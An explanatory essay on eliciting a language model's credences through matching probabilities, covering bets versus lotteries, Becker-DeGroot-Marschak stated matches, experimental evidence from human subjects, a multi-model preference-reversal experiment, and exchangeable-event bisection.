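# Matching probabilities: measuring a language model's credences by choices between bets and lotteries

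## What a matching probability is and why to seek one from a language model

A matching probability measures how likely someone thinks an event is, based on their choices between gambles. Experimental economists use it with people to avoid relying on the numbers they state. The same procedure works on a language model, a program such as Claude or GPT that continues text, because the subject only has to choose repeatedly between two described options.

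For example, a model might be asked to choose between two options that each pay either 100 dollars or nothing. Option A pays if the 2027 Atlantic hurricane season has more than fifteen named storms. Option B pays if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 60 red and 40 blue balls is red, which is a 60% chance. If the model picks B, the experimenter removes some red balls and offers the choice again. If it picks A, the experimenter adds some red balls instead. Suppose the model picks A whenever B's chance of paying is below 45%, and B whenever it is above 45%. Its matching probability for more than fifteen named storms is then 0.45.

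Option A is an event bet, which pays a prize if a named uncertain event happens and nothing otherwise. Option B is an objective lottery, which pays the same prize with a chance that the chooser is told. The matching probability is the lottery chance at which the chooser is indifferent between the two. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2024), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, define it this way, as the proportion of red balls at which a subject is indifferent between betting on red and betting on the event.

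The experimenter wants to know the chooser's credence, its degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A matching probability only describes choices, so inferring a credence from it requires an argument.

### Why the prize drops out

The argument assumes that the chooser maximizes expected utility. Such a chooser attaches to each outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome, weights each utility by the probability of the outcome, and takes the option with the larger total. Let *p* be its credence in the event and *q* the lottery's chance. Then:

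- value of the event bet = *p* × u(prize) + (1 − *p*) × u(nothing)
- value of the objective lottery = *q* × u(prize) + (1 − *q*) × u(nothing)
- difference = (*p* − *q*) × (u(prize) − u(nothing))

If the chooser prefers the prize to nothing, the last bracket is positive, and the sign of the difference depends only on *p* and *q*. The chooser takes the event bet when its credence exceeds the lottery's chance, takes the lottery when its credence is lower, and is indifferent when the two are equal, so the matching probability equals the credence. A larger prize increases the difference in expected utility but doesn't change which option is better. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, proves a similar result for a more elaborate bet, in which the chooser divides lottery tickets between an event and its opposite. With a single fixed prize, the best division is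 again the same whatever the chooser's utility function.

The advantage is clearest in comparison with the older method, which is to find out what someone would pay for a bet. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares that method to weighing. A bet that pays £1 if it rains goes on one side of the balance and a price goes on the other. The price that balances the bet gives the degree of belief, and the £1 stake serves as the standard kilogram. But money is a poor unit of measurement because most people care less about a second million than about the first, and the textbook concludes that the betting interpretation, taken as a definition of belief, is indefensible.

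Suppose a chooser's utility is the square root of the money it receives, and its credence in some event is 0.6. A bet that pays 100 if the event happens has an expected utility of 0.6 × √100 = 6. A sure 36 has the same utility, so the chooser will pay at most 36 for the bet. An experimenter who divides this price by the prize would infer a credence of 0.36. For this chooser, that method always gives the square of the credence, so 0.9 comes out as 0.81 and 0.5 as 0.25. If the chooser instead compares the bet with a lottery that pays 100 with probability *q*, the bet's expected utility is still 6 and the lottery's is 10*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.6, which is the chooser's credence.

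An experimenter could in principle correct the price after measuring the subject's utility for money. This is laborious with people, and with a language model it is hard to say what is being measured, because the model has no expenses and the prize is usually imaginary. The matching method requires only that the model choose as if winning were better than not winning.

Attitudes to risk also distort prices, even for someone who values every dollar alike. In *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, Neth (2019) describes Bob, who is sure that a coin is fair but pays at most 10 cents for a gamble that returns a dollar on heads. His price suggests a credence of 0.1. Neth models Bob with a theory by Lara Buchak in which a risk function *r* converts each probability into a decision weight, so the price reveals *r*(*p*), which depends on both belief and caution. In the matching choice, Bob compares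 *r*(½) for the coin with *r*(*q*) for the lottery. Because *r* always rises with probability, the two are equal only at *q* = ½. Neth makes the corresponding point about choosing between a bet on an event and a bet against it. Neither bet offers a sure thing, so even a cautious chooser should want the better prize on the more likely event.

The method still assumes, among other things, that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. Suppose the prize is an umbrella, worth 10 units of utility on a wet day and 2 on a dry one, and the event is rain, in which the chooser has a credence of 0.3. The event bet gives an umbrella only if it rains, so it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. The lottery gives one with probability *q* whatever the weather, so it is worth *q* × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2), or 4.4*q*. The chooser is indifferent between them when *q* is about 0.68, more than twice the credence.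 Money is less likely to have this problem, though its value would also change if the event were a currency collapse.

The act of choosing must also not change the event. The textbook's author is confident of buying no bets today, but would be foolish to bet on that, because buying the bet would make it false. A bet on what a language model will write later in the same answer has the same problem. The derivation also treats a 60% chance from an urn and a 60% hunch as interchangeable. This fails for a chooser with ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones that does not come from thinking the event less likely.

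### Where the idea comes from

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey sought "a purely psychological method of measuring belief". In Neth's reconstruction, the experimenter finds a good outcome *b*, a bad one *w* and a middling one *m*, such that the subject is indifferent between *m* for certain and a gamble that yields *b* if the event happens and *w* if it does not. The subject's credence in the event is then (u(*m*) − u(*w*)) / (u(*b*) − u(*w*)). This is the pricing method adjusted to account for utilities. It works for an expected-utility maximizer, but the experimenter must know the utilities first.

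Ramsey had a method for measuring degrees of belief. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, a later account of it, explains that the experimenter first finds a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the subject and which the subject thinks is as likely to be true as false. The experimenter uses this proposition to measure how strongly the subject prefers one prospect to another, and then derives degrees of belief from those measurements. To test whether the subject thinks a proposition is as likely as not, the experimenter offers a choice between two bets. One gives *b* if the proposition is true and *w* if it is false, and the other swaps the two outcomes. If the subject is indifferent between the bets, the proposition passes. The experimenter doesn't need to know the subject's utilities, because both bets have the same prizes. This test already uses the idea of matching, but only for a probability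 of one half. Lotteries with known chances extend it to all other probabilities.

Galavotti (1991), in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, identifies the French mathematician Émile Borel's 1924 review of John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* as the only anticipation of Ramsey's definition of probability as degree of belief. Gallo and Diniz (2018), in *The Beginnings of Axiomatic Subjective Probability*, looked for the earliest explicit definitions in terms of betting odds and found two authors who preceded Ramsey, one of them Borel. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at a betting definition independently around 1930. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* gives it as the ratio of the sum a person would stake for a given prize to the prize itself. Because this ratio is a price, it misstates the square-root chooser's credence in the way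 described above.

Abdellaoui and colleagues cite another work by Borel, from 1939, and a 1963 paper by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann for the comparison with a known chance. Anscombe and Aumann distinguished "horse lotteries", where the chooser has to judge the chances, from "roulette lotteries", where the chances are given. They put both into one theory of choice, which justified using known chances to measure beliefs about uncertain events. Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decision Analysis* (1968) then taught the comparison as a practical method, in which a decision maker judges an uncertain event against reference lotteries.

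### How a language model produces a choice

All of these authors had people in mind, and a language model arrives at "A" or "B" rather differently. Keeling and Street (2024) describe the process in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into next-token probabilities, which sum to 1. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because this drawing, called sampling, is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

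How much the answers differ depends partly on a setting called temperature, written *T*. The probability of token *k* is exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where *x*ₖ is the token's logit. Suppose the model can answer only "A" or "B", and the logit for "A" is higher by 1. The model then answers "A" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, 62% at 2, and almost always near 0. Other settings have similar effects. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, so a low threshold makes almost any model look certain.

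The share of runs in which a model picks the event bet depends on the sampling temperature, which the experimenter sets, so that share doesn't measure the model's credence. But if the two answers have equal logits, the model is equally likely to pick either one at every temperature above zero. Its point of indifference therefore doesn't depend on temperature, at least when the answer is a single token.

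Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Their final choice then depends on which line of reasoning was sampled. Once a model has written two paragraphs that conclude in favor of the lottery, option B, the next-token probability of "B" is close to 1. That probability reflects the conclusion the model has just written more than how it is split between the options. To measure the split, an experimenter has to sample the reasoning and answer many times and count how often the model chooses each option.

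It is easy to repeat a choice with a language model, because each run can start from a fresh context, which is the text that the model continues. Nothing carries over between runs unless someone attaches a memory to the system. A person who meets the same choice for the fortieth time, by contrast, remembers the earlier answers and may stick to them out of pride or vary them out of boredom. Putting all forty choices into one conversation removes the model's advantage, because the earlier choices are then part of the context.

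### Stated numbers and token probabilities

A quicker way to get a probability from a model is to ask how likely the event is and read the number it writes, called its stated probability. Another is to ask a yes-or-no question and look up the next-token probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street examine both methods and doubt that either reliably tracks what a model believes, if it believes anything.

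Keeling and Street first object that stated probabilities are produced by sampling. A model that writes "95%" might have written "90%" on another run, so no single report can be its credence. An experimenter could instead ask a hundred times and see where the answers cluster. Keeling and Street allow that this might work, provided the experimenter keeps the temperature at its training value (typically 1) and doesn't cut off unlikely tokens, but they find no explanation of why the answers should cluster at the credence.

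A deeper worry is that a model may only be imitating people when it states a probability. Models are trained on human writing in which people often say how sure they are, so a model could learn to give the figure a sensible person would give in some context without that figure reflecting any state of its own. Good calibration does not rule this out. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 80% are true, and a model that copied a calibrated expert would be calibrated too.

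Using token probabilities avoids having to ask the model for a number, but a token probability is the probability of a word, not a degree of confidence in a proposition. Keeling and Street try to derive a credence from token probabilities, using the question whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Taking the probability of "Yes" as the credence ignores "sure" and "absolutely", which mean the same thing. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words helps, but the model also gives a little probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no add up to less than 1. Dividing each total by their sum fixes that but leaves out "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an opinion, and nobody has a principled way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Even a perfect formula would give different results for "Did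 Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", because models assign different token probabilities after different wordings.

To measure a matching probability, the experimenter sets a lottery's chance of winning and has the model choose between the lottery and a bet on the event. The model doesn't have to state a probability, and nobody has to sort its vocabulary into yes-words and no-words. If the lottery's chance is 60%, the model has to treat the event as more or less likely than 60% in deciding what to do, which is closer to the role a credence is supposed to play. The stated probability, the token probability and the matching probability can all differ. A model might write "90%" when asked about the hurricane season, put 0.97 on the token "Yes", and still prefer a 75% lottery to the bet on the event. The choice is then the better guide to how the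 model would act on the forecast, which is what people want to know for many purposes.

Asking a model to choose between a bet and a lottery may not solve the problems with asking it to state a probability. The choice is also sampled text, the wording of the options can also affect it, and the model could imitate a gambler's choices as easily as a forecaster's stated probabilities.

### Whether a model has credences to measure

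Seeking a matching probability from a language model assumes that the model has credences. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence mostly mean it literally, that it is at least plausible that models have credences, and that the evidence was inconclusive as of 2024.

One reason to think language models have credences is that they do things that are hard to explain if they register nothing about the world. A model can navigate a simulated space by typing "move left" and "move right" and then describe the layout, and degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability. Researchers have also trained small networks, called probes, to read a model's internal activations, and these probes can distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance. Skeptics reply that statistical patterns in language might account for the navigation, and that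 information about truth inside a network need not be a belief. A probe would succeed just as well if it were detecting something like desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even if a model does represent statements as true or false, it may not represent degrees of confidence in them.

The disagreement is partly over what a credence is. Mentalists hold that credences are real states of mind that, together with desires, cause behavior. Behaviorists, a tradition that includes the statistician Leonard Savage and much of economics, treat credences as a way of summarizing choices. On their view, if an agent's preferences are orderly enough, a probability function represents them, and the agent's credences are the values of that function. Keeling and Street take researchers on language models to be mentalists, partly because these researchers offer stated numbers and answer frequencies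 as evidence, whereas a behaviorist would need consistent choices.

If a model's choices over many bets and lotteries fit a single set of matching probabilities, a behaviorist would say that the model has those credences, whatever causes the choices. A mentalist would say that the choices might have some cause other than credences, and would want to know what inside the model produces them. But a mentalist also expects credences to guide choice, so on either view, choices that fit no set of probabilities would be evidence against the model having credences.

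## Choosing a procedure: a series of choices or a stated match

An experimenter can find a matching probability by offering a series of choices between the event bet and a lottery, changing the lottery's chance each time, as in the hurricane example. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask for a stated match, which is the lottery chance at which the chooser says it would switch from one to the other. This takes one question instead of many, but the chooser could name any number, so economists add a payment rule that makes the truthful number the best one to give.

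### Why the truthful number is best

The chooser states a threshold *r*. A computer then draws a number *q* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If *q* is at least *r*, the chooser gets a lottery that wins with chance *q*. If *q* is below *r*, the chooser gets the event bet. Both pay the same prize.

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a rule of this kind for prices in 1964. A buyer names the most they would pay for something, then buys it at a randomly drawn price if that price is no higher than their figure. The figure affects whether they buy but not what they pay, so naming a lower one gains them nothing. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* traces the version for probabilities to Cedric Smith in 1961 and to an experiment by Ducharme and Donnell in 1973. Several economists later rediscovered it, and Edi Karni analyzed it formally in 2009.

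Let *p* be the chooser's credence in the event. There are two ways to win:

- The draw falls below *r*, which has probability *r*, and the event bet then wins with chance *p*. This contributes *rp*.
- The draw is *r* or more, which has probability 1 − *r*. Such draws average (1 + *r*)/2, so this contributes (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*)/2, or (1 − *r*²)/2.

The total chance of winning is therefore *rp* + (1 − *r*²)/2. Rearranged, this is

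(1 + *p*²)/2 − (*r* − *p*)²/2.

The first term doesn't depend on the stated threshold *r*. The second is zero when *r* equals *p* and otherwise lowers the chance of winning by (*r* − *p*)²/2. So the best threshold is the credence *p*.

Gajdos, Massoni and Vergnaud, in *Confidence Measurement in the Light of Signal Detection Theory*, prove that truth is best without this algebra, by going through the possible draws. Suppose the credence is 0.6 and the chooser considers stating 0.7:

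| Draw | Chooser states 0.6 | Chooser states 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | event bet | event bet |
| between 0.6 and 0.7 | lottery, which wins more than 60% of the time | event bet, which wins 60% of the time |
| above 0.7 | lottery | lottery |

Exaggeration matters only when the draw falls between the chooser's credence and the stated number, and then the chooser gets the worse option. If the credence is 0.6, understating it as 0.5 can also do this, because a draw of 0.55 then gives the chooser a 55% lottery in place of a 60% bet. The argument holds even if the draws aren't equally likely and the chooser doesn't maximize expected utility, as long as the chooser prefers a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one.

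The penalty for a wrong answer is small, however. With a credence of 0.6, stating 0.6 gives a 68% chance of winning and stating 0.7 gives 67.5%, a difference worth 50 cents on average if the prize is 100 dollars. The draw lands between 0.6 and 0.7 only a tenth of the time, and the chooser then gives up five percentage points on average. An error of twenty points lowers the overall chance of winning by two points.

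Other payment rules do only a little better. The best known is the quadratic scoring rule, which penalizes a stated probability in proportion to the square of its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Healy's course slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), compare the two rules when both pay in chances of winning a prize. The quadratic rule's incentive is twice as steep, so the same error would reduce the chance of winning by one percentage point instead of half a point. Healy also shows that any other scoring rule that pays this way has a weaker incentive than the quadratic rule at some probability.

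An experimenter can strengthen the incentive by drawing *q* from a narrower range. If the draws run only from 0.5 to 0.8, a chooser who states 0.7 instead of 0.6 loses about 1.7 points on average. But the chooser can also infer from the range roughly where the experimenter expects the answer to lie.

### The stated match as a list of choices

A stated match can also stand in for a long series of choices, and Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it that way. The experimenter describes a list of 100 questions. The first is a choice between 20 dollars if the event happens and a 1% chance of 20 dollars, the next raises the chance to 2%, and so on up to 100%. The experimenter will pick one question at random and give the subject whichever option they chose there. Nearly everyone will take the event bet at the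 top and the lottery at the bottom, so the subject can save time by naming the question at which they would switch, and the experimenter fills in the other answers.

A false answer in any row can only replace the option the subject prefers with one they like less. Healy concludes that a subject will answer truthfully as long as they never choose a gamble that is worse whichever row is picked. The experimenter must also be able to check whether the event happened, and Healy knows of no payment rule that strictly rewards truthful answers about events nobody can verify.

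The argument also requires that an answer in one row has no effect on the other rows. A series of choices can break this condition if the experimenter adjusts the lottery after each answer. Suppose a chooser with a credence of 0.6 first chooses between the event bet and a 70% lottery. If it takes the lottery, the next lottery will offer 50%, and if it takes the event bet, the next will offer 90%. One of the two choices, picked at random, will count. A truthful chooser takes the 70% lottery and then the event bet, so its average chance of winning is 65%. A chooser that falsely takes the event bet first can then take the 90% lottery, which raises its average chance to 75%. A chooser that understands the adjustment therefore has a reason to pretend to be more confident than it is.

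The experimenter can prevent this with people by fixing all the lotteries beforehand. Running each choice in a fresh context also works for a language model, because the model then has no evidence that its answer will affect a later offer.

### Lists, clocks and stated numbers in experiments with people

In theory, a list of choices and a stated match should give the same answer. Holt and Smith compared them in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu* (2016), using a task with a known solution. A computer picked one of two cups with equal probability. The red cup held two red marbles and one blue, and the blue cup held two blue and one red. Subjects saw marbles drawn with replacement from the chosen cup and judged the probability that it was the red cup. The correct probability is 2/3 after one red marble and 4/5 after two red marbles.

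One group chose between a bet on the red cup and lotteries spaced ten percentage points apart, then picked an exact switching point within the interval where their choice had changed. A second group stated a match by typing a whole number from 0 to 100, which the computer compared with a random draw. A third group answered under a quadratic scoring rule. The prize was two dollars. The first group gave the correct answer more often than the others and had smaller errors on average. Healy reports that the stated match still did better than the quadratic rule.

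However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing. Holt and Smith's instructions asked the second group for the "chances out of 100" that the cup was red, which is a probability rather than a switching point. The list group also finished by selecting an exact number.

The advantage of the list did not reappear in 2015, when economists in Melbourne gave 125 people a similar task. A list and two versions of the stated match produced errors of about the same size. Sessions with the list took longest, averaging 1,212 seconds, compared with 850 for the quickest version, which explained the random draw as chips in a bag. People using the list gave fewer answers of exactly 0 or 100, but 17% of their answers after seeing a dark ball were 33, which would have been correct for a light one. Some may have lost track of the ball's color while working through the rows. In a follow-up with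 the quickest version, the economists gave only some subjects the practice quiz. Those who took it had an average error of 11.2 percentage points, compared with 20.4 for those who didn't, a much larger difference than any between the formats.

Subjects in Hao and Houser's *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (2011) did not have to estimate the probability they were matching. All 130 knew that bag A held ten chips, of which two were white (or three, for half of the subjects). Bag B also held ten chips, between one and nine of them white. A white chip paid ten dollars and a black one paid one dollar. In the "declarative" version, subjects stated how many white chips bag B would need for them to switch to it. In the "clock" version, a screen counted up from 1, one step every five seconds, until it reached the number of white chips in bag B. Subjects could press a key at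 any point to switch to bag B, and anyone who had not pressed it when the counting stopped drew from bag A. The clock version replaces the stated match with a series of decisions about whether to switch now.

In the first round, only 47% of the declarative group gave a best answer, although it was just the number of white chips in bag A, or one more. With the clock, 64% of the recorded answers were best. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In a second round, after subjects had tried one version or the other, the figures were nearly equal, at 57% and 60%.

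The clock's 64% leaves out the 39% of subjects for whom the counting stopped before they pressed the key. Hao and Houser show that these omissions can raise the score without anyone answering better. Suppose half of the subjects answer truthfully and the rest answer at random. If the true probability is 0.25, the truthful subjects tend to press early, and they make up 60% of the recorded answers. If the true probability is 0.8, the counting usually stops before they press, and their share falls to 29%. The experiment used probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, which favor the clock. To check whether omissions explained the whole difference between the procedures, Hao and Houser discarded declarative answers at random in the way the clock would have. The most common remaining answer was 0.1, whereas with the clock it was 0.3, so subjects seem to have understood the clock better at first.

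Other experiments compare the stated match with different ways of asking for a number. Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud (2016), in *In search of good probability assessors*, measured people's confidence in their own answers on a cognitive task and a perceptual one, and judged each method by how well confidence tracked success. The matching probability did best. In the related experiment by Gajdos and colleagues, people saw two circles of dots for about a second, said which held more, and gave their confidence. Between 35 and 40 subjects used each method, and each subject did 100 trials. One group rated its confidence on a scale with no payment for the rating, one reported it under a quadratic scoring rule, and one stated the smallest chance of winning ten cents that it would accept in exchange for a ticket that paid ten cents if its answer was right. Gajdos and colleagues calculated from each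 person's success rate how confident that person ought to be, and the stated match came closest to this benchmark.

These results are encouraging for stated matches, but neither experiment tested a series of choices, and other comparisons were less favorable. Healy and Kagel list a 2002 experiment by Huck and Weizsäcker in which a quadratic scoring rule beat a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* compared the random-draw rule and a quadratic rule with paying people a flat fee. People found the random-draw rule hardest to understand, and average accuracy was the same for all three.

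Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared plain introspection with five methods that reward truthful answers. Subjects played a simple two-player game and stated their beliefs about what the other player would do. The rewarded methods were no more accurate than introspection, and their probabilities were no closer to adding up to 1, but they better predicted what the subjects themselves went on to do. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, cite an earlier version of this work as finding few differences among the rewarded methods. For someone who wants to know how a chooser will act on a belief, predicting behavior better may matter more than the lack of extra accuracy.

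The layout of the choices can also affect whether people answer truthfully. Healy describes an experiment with Alexander Brown in which people did not answer truthfully when all the rows of a list appeared on one screen, but did when each row had its own screen and the rows came in random order. Brown and Healy suspect that people treat a single list as one big decision. Healy still recommends the list, because asking about each row separately is seldom practical.

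### Which procedure suits a language model

Asking about each row separately is practical with a language model, because each question can start from a fresh context. Each choice is then a separate piece of evidence. If all the rows go into one prompt, a single switch between the bet and the lottery is mainly evidence that the model can keep a list consistent, and the result is close to a stated match.

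Within the situation the model is considering, an error also reduces the chance of winning more in a separate choice than in a stated match. If the model's credence is 0.6 and the lottery offers a 70% chance, taking the event bet gives up ten percentage points of winning chance. Stating a match that is off by ten points gives up half a point. This advantage disappears when people are paid for one row out of a hundred, because each row is unlikely to count, but an experimenter can describe each choice to a model as the only one.

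The prize is usually imaginary, so a payment rule can't motivate a model to take more care, as it might a student in a laboratory. The rule can only affect the answer if the model takes it into account when deciding what to write. A capable model may recognize the random-draw rule from economics texts, recall that the truthful answer is best, and write down the number it would have given if asked for a probability. Its stated match is then just a stated probability, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either reflects a credence. A less capable model may misread the rule. For example, a model with a credence of 0.6 may treat the threshold as a bid and state 0.7 in the hope of a better lottery. It would then turn down lotteries between 60% and 70% that it should have accepted.

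The main objection to a stated match is that the model again has to write a number, so any problems with written numbers remain. A series of choices only partly avoids these problems, because the model still has to read the lottery's chance and may compare it with a probability it has worked out in its reasoning.

The main objection to a series of choices is the number of calls it requires. An experimenter who tests eleven lottery chances, presents the options in both orders and repeats each question twenty times needs 440 calls for one event, while asking for a stated match twenty times takes only 20. Bisection, which halves the remaining range after each choice, narrows the range to less than one percentage point in seven choices, but a single stray choice can make it keep the wrong half.

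An experiment from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that models give the same answer under both procedures. If they did, the procedure that takes less computation would be the obvious choice. The experiment tested for preference reversals, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in people in the early 1970s. A person shows a preference reversal by choosing one gamble over another and then putting a higher price on the gamble they rejected. This typically happens when one gamble offers a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize, such as an 80% chance of 10 dollars and a 25% chance of 32 dollars.

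The experiment used 28 pairs of this kind, along with eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. For every pair, the experimenter asked each model, in separate calls, which gamble it preferred and what selling price it would put on each. Each question had three wordings, and each wording was repeated ten times, for a total of 25,920 calls.

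The experimenter measured how often a choice and a pair of prices, each drawn at random, would rank the two gambles differently. Let *c* be the share of runs in which the model chose the safer gamble, and *v* the share of price comparisons in which that gamble got the higher price, counting ties as half. The rate of disagreement is *c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*. If a model chose the safer gamble 80% of the time but priced it higher 35% of the time, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

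With the main wording, the models' choices and prices disagreed in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. A model that chose and priced at random would disagree in 50% of cases, so the direction of the disagreements is better evidence than their frequency. Most went the same way. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in 9.5%. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%.

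The experimenter also calculated the least disagreement the shares allow, which is the difference between *c* and *v*. In the example above, the model favors the safer gamble 80% of the time in one task and 35% in the other, so at least 45% of cases must conflict however the choices and prices are paired. In the actual data this minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest, so random variation can't account for most of the conflict. More reasoning reduced the disagreement in all four models, but nearly all of what remained was disagreement that random variation can't explain. The models rarely contradicted themselves on pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, so they could evidently compare gambles.

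The experiment asked for prices in money, not matching probabilities, so applying its result to stated matches is an inference. One explanation of preference reversals is that pricing a bet draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning. If that is right, stated matches should be less affected, because the event bet and the lottery pay the same prize and differ only in their chances. Models may instead have learned separate habits for recommending options and for producing figures, in which case stated matches could be just as affected as prices. They may also have learned the pattern from the many published examples of preference reversals. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

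A direct test would take little compute. If a model states a match of 0.45 for the hurricane season, the experimenter can have it choose between the event bet and a 35% lottery, and between the event bet and a 55% lottery, a few dozen times each in fresh contexts. It should mostly choose the event bet over the 35% lottery and the 55% lottery over the event bet. If it mostly chooses the event bet over both lotteries, its choices put the matching probability above 0.55, and the stated match does not describe how the model chooses.

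The two procedures also work well together. The experimenter can first ask for a stated match, in a separate context, and use it to decide which lotteries to offer. If the stated match is 0.45, most of the lotteries might offer a 25% to 65% chance of winning, with a few at 10% and 90% in case the stated match is far off. The final estimate should come only from the choices, so that an error in the stated match wastes some calls but doesn't directly affect the result.

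## Matching events to each other instead of to a lottery

An experimenter can also measure credences without a lottery, by having the model choose between bets on two events. If both bets pay the same prize and the model is indifferent between them, its credences in the two events are presumably equal. Such events are called exchangeable, because swapping one for the other as the winning condition leaves a bet equally attractive to the model. Ramsey's test for a credence of one half used a single comparison of this kind. The exchangeability method repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller parts of a range.

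Raiffa's *Decision Analysis* also described this method. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how analysts at the Stanford Research Institute turned people's judgments about uncertain quantities into probabilities. One of their techniques was to have people choose between parts of a range.

### Splitting a range in half, and in half again

Suppose the experimenter wants a model's credence that a weather station will record more than 80 mm of rain in October 2027. The experimenter starts with two bets that each pay 100 dollars. One wins if the month's rainfall is below 100 mm, the other if it is 100 mm or more. The model bets on less than 100 mm, so the experimenter lowers the boundary to 50 mm. The model now bets on 50 mm or more, so the experimenter raises the boundary to 75 mm, using bisection as before but on millimeters of rain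 instead of chances.

Suppose the search ends at 60 mm, where the model is indifferent. Exactly one of the two bets must win, so the model's credences in them should add up to 1. Since they are equal, each is 0.5, and 60 mm is the median.

The experimenter then splits each half in the same way. The model chooses between a bet on less than 30 mm and a bet on 30 to 60 mm, and the boundary moves until the model is indifferent, say at 40 mm. In the upper half, suppose the same happens at 85 mm. These boundaries are the quartiles, and the range now has four parts:

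| Rainfall | Credence |
|---|---|
| below 40 mm | 0.25 |
| 40 to 60 mm | 0.25 |
| 60 to 85 mm | 0.25 |
| above 85 mm | 0.25 |

Because 80 mm lies between 60 and 85, the credence in more than 80 mm must be between 0.25 and 0.5. To get a single figure, the experimenter can assume that the credence between 60 and 85 mm is spread evenly. Since 80 mm is four fifths of the way from 60 to 85, 0.2 of the 0.25 then lies below it. Adding the 0.5 below 60 mm gives 0.7, which leaves a credence of 0.3 in more than 80 mm. With another split, the estimate would depend less on this assumption. If the model divided the 60 to 85 mm part at 71 mm, the credence would have to be between 0.25 and 0.375, and interpolation would give 0.295.

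Finding all three boundaries to within a millimeter, in a range from 0 to 200 mm, takes about 22 choices, compared with seven for matching one event to a lottery. But the extra choices give an approximate credence for any amount of rain, not just 80 mm.

### Why no chance has to be stated

The experimenter in this example mentions only millimeters. The figure of one half comes from dividing all the possible outcomes between two bets, so the model never has to read a percentage or compare the weather with an urn. The model may still rely on a number it recalls, such as the station's average October rainfall, and bet on whichever side of the boundary contains it. Its choices would then locate the average instead of the median, and for rainfall the average is usually higher because a few very wet months pull it up.

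The method also has an advantage if the model has ambiguity aversion. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, explain this by grouping events into sources of uncertainty. A source is a set of events that a common mechanism generates, such as the temperature in Paris or the draws from one urn. For each source *S*, a function *w*ₛ converts the chooser's credence *p* into a willingness to bet, and the value of a bet is

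*w*ₛ(*p*) × u(prize) + (1 − *w*ₛ(*p*)) × u(nothing).

A chooser who dislikes betting on the weather has a low *w*ₛ for weather. But *w*ₛ always rises with the credence *p*, so the chooser still prefers whichever of two weather bets has the higher credence, and is indifferent only when the credences are equal. An objective lottery is a different source, with its own function *w*. The chooser is indifferent between a lottery with probability *q* and a bet on an event when *w*(*q*) = *w*ₛ(*p*), so *q* and *p* can differ.

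For example, suppose a chooser leaves known chances unchanged, so that *w*(*q*) = *q*, but squares its credences about the weather. Its credence in less than 60 mm of rain is 0.5. It treats a bet on that event like a 25% lottery, so its matching probability is 0.25, half its credence. When it compares less than 60 mm with more than 60 mm, both bets have a weight of 0.25, and the experimenter correctly finds the median at 60 mm.

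The dislike cancels only if it is uniform within the source. A model that treated its estimates for floods as less reliable than those for ordinary months would tend to avoid the wetter bet, and the boundary would end up too low. Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore require more for exchangeability than indifference between two simple bets. Swapping the prizes attached to the two events must not change the value of any gamble, whatever it pays on other events.

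They first tested for uniformity with 67 students and an urn that held eight balls in an unknown mixture of up to eight colors. The students chose between bets on the colors and rising sure payments. On average they valued bets on the same number of colors about equally, and only one student's answers clearly departed from this pattern. This was an easy test because nothing distinguished one color from another. Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, also found in an experiment that differences between sources aren't a problem for the method.

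### Propositions without a range, and errors that spread

Many propositions that people ask models about have no range to split. If the proposition is that a parliament will pass a certain bill this year, the experimenter can offer a bet on it and a bet against it, but the choice shows only whether the model's credence is above or below one half. Sometimes the experimenter can find a range, for instance by asking about the date on which the bill passes and counting "never" as the far end.

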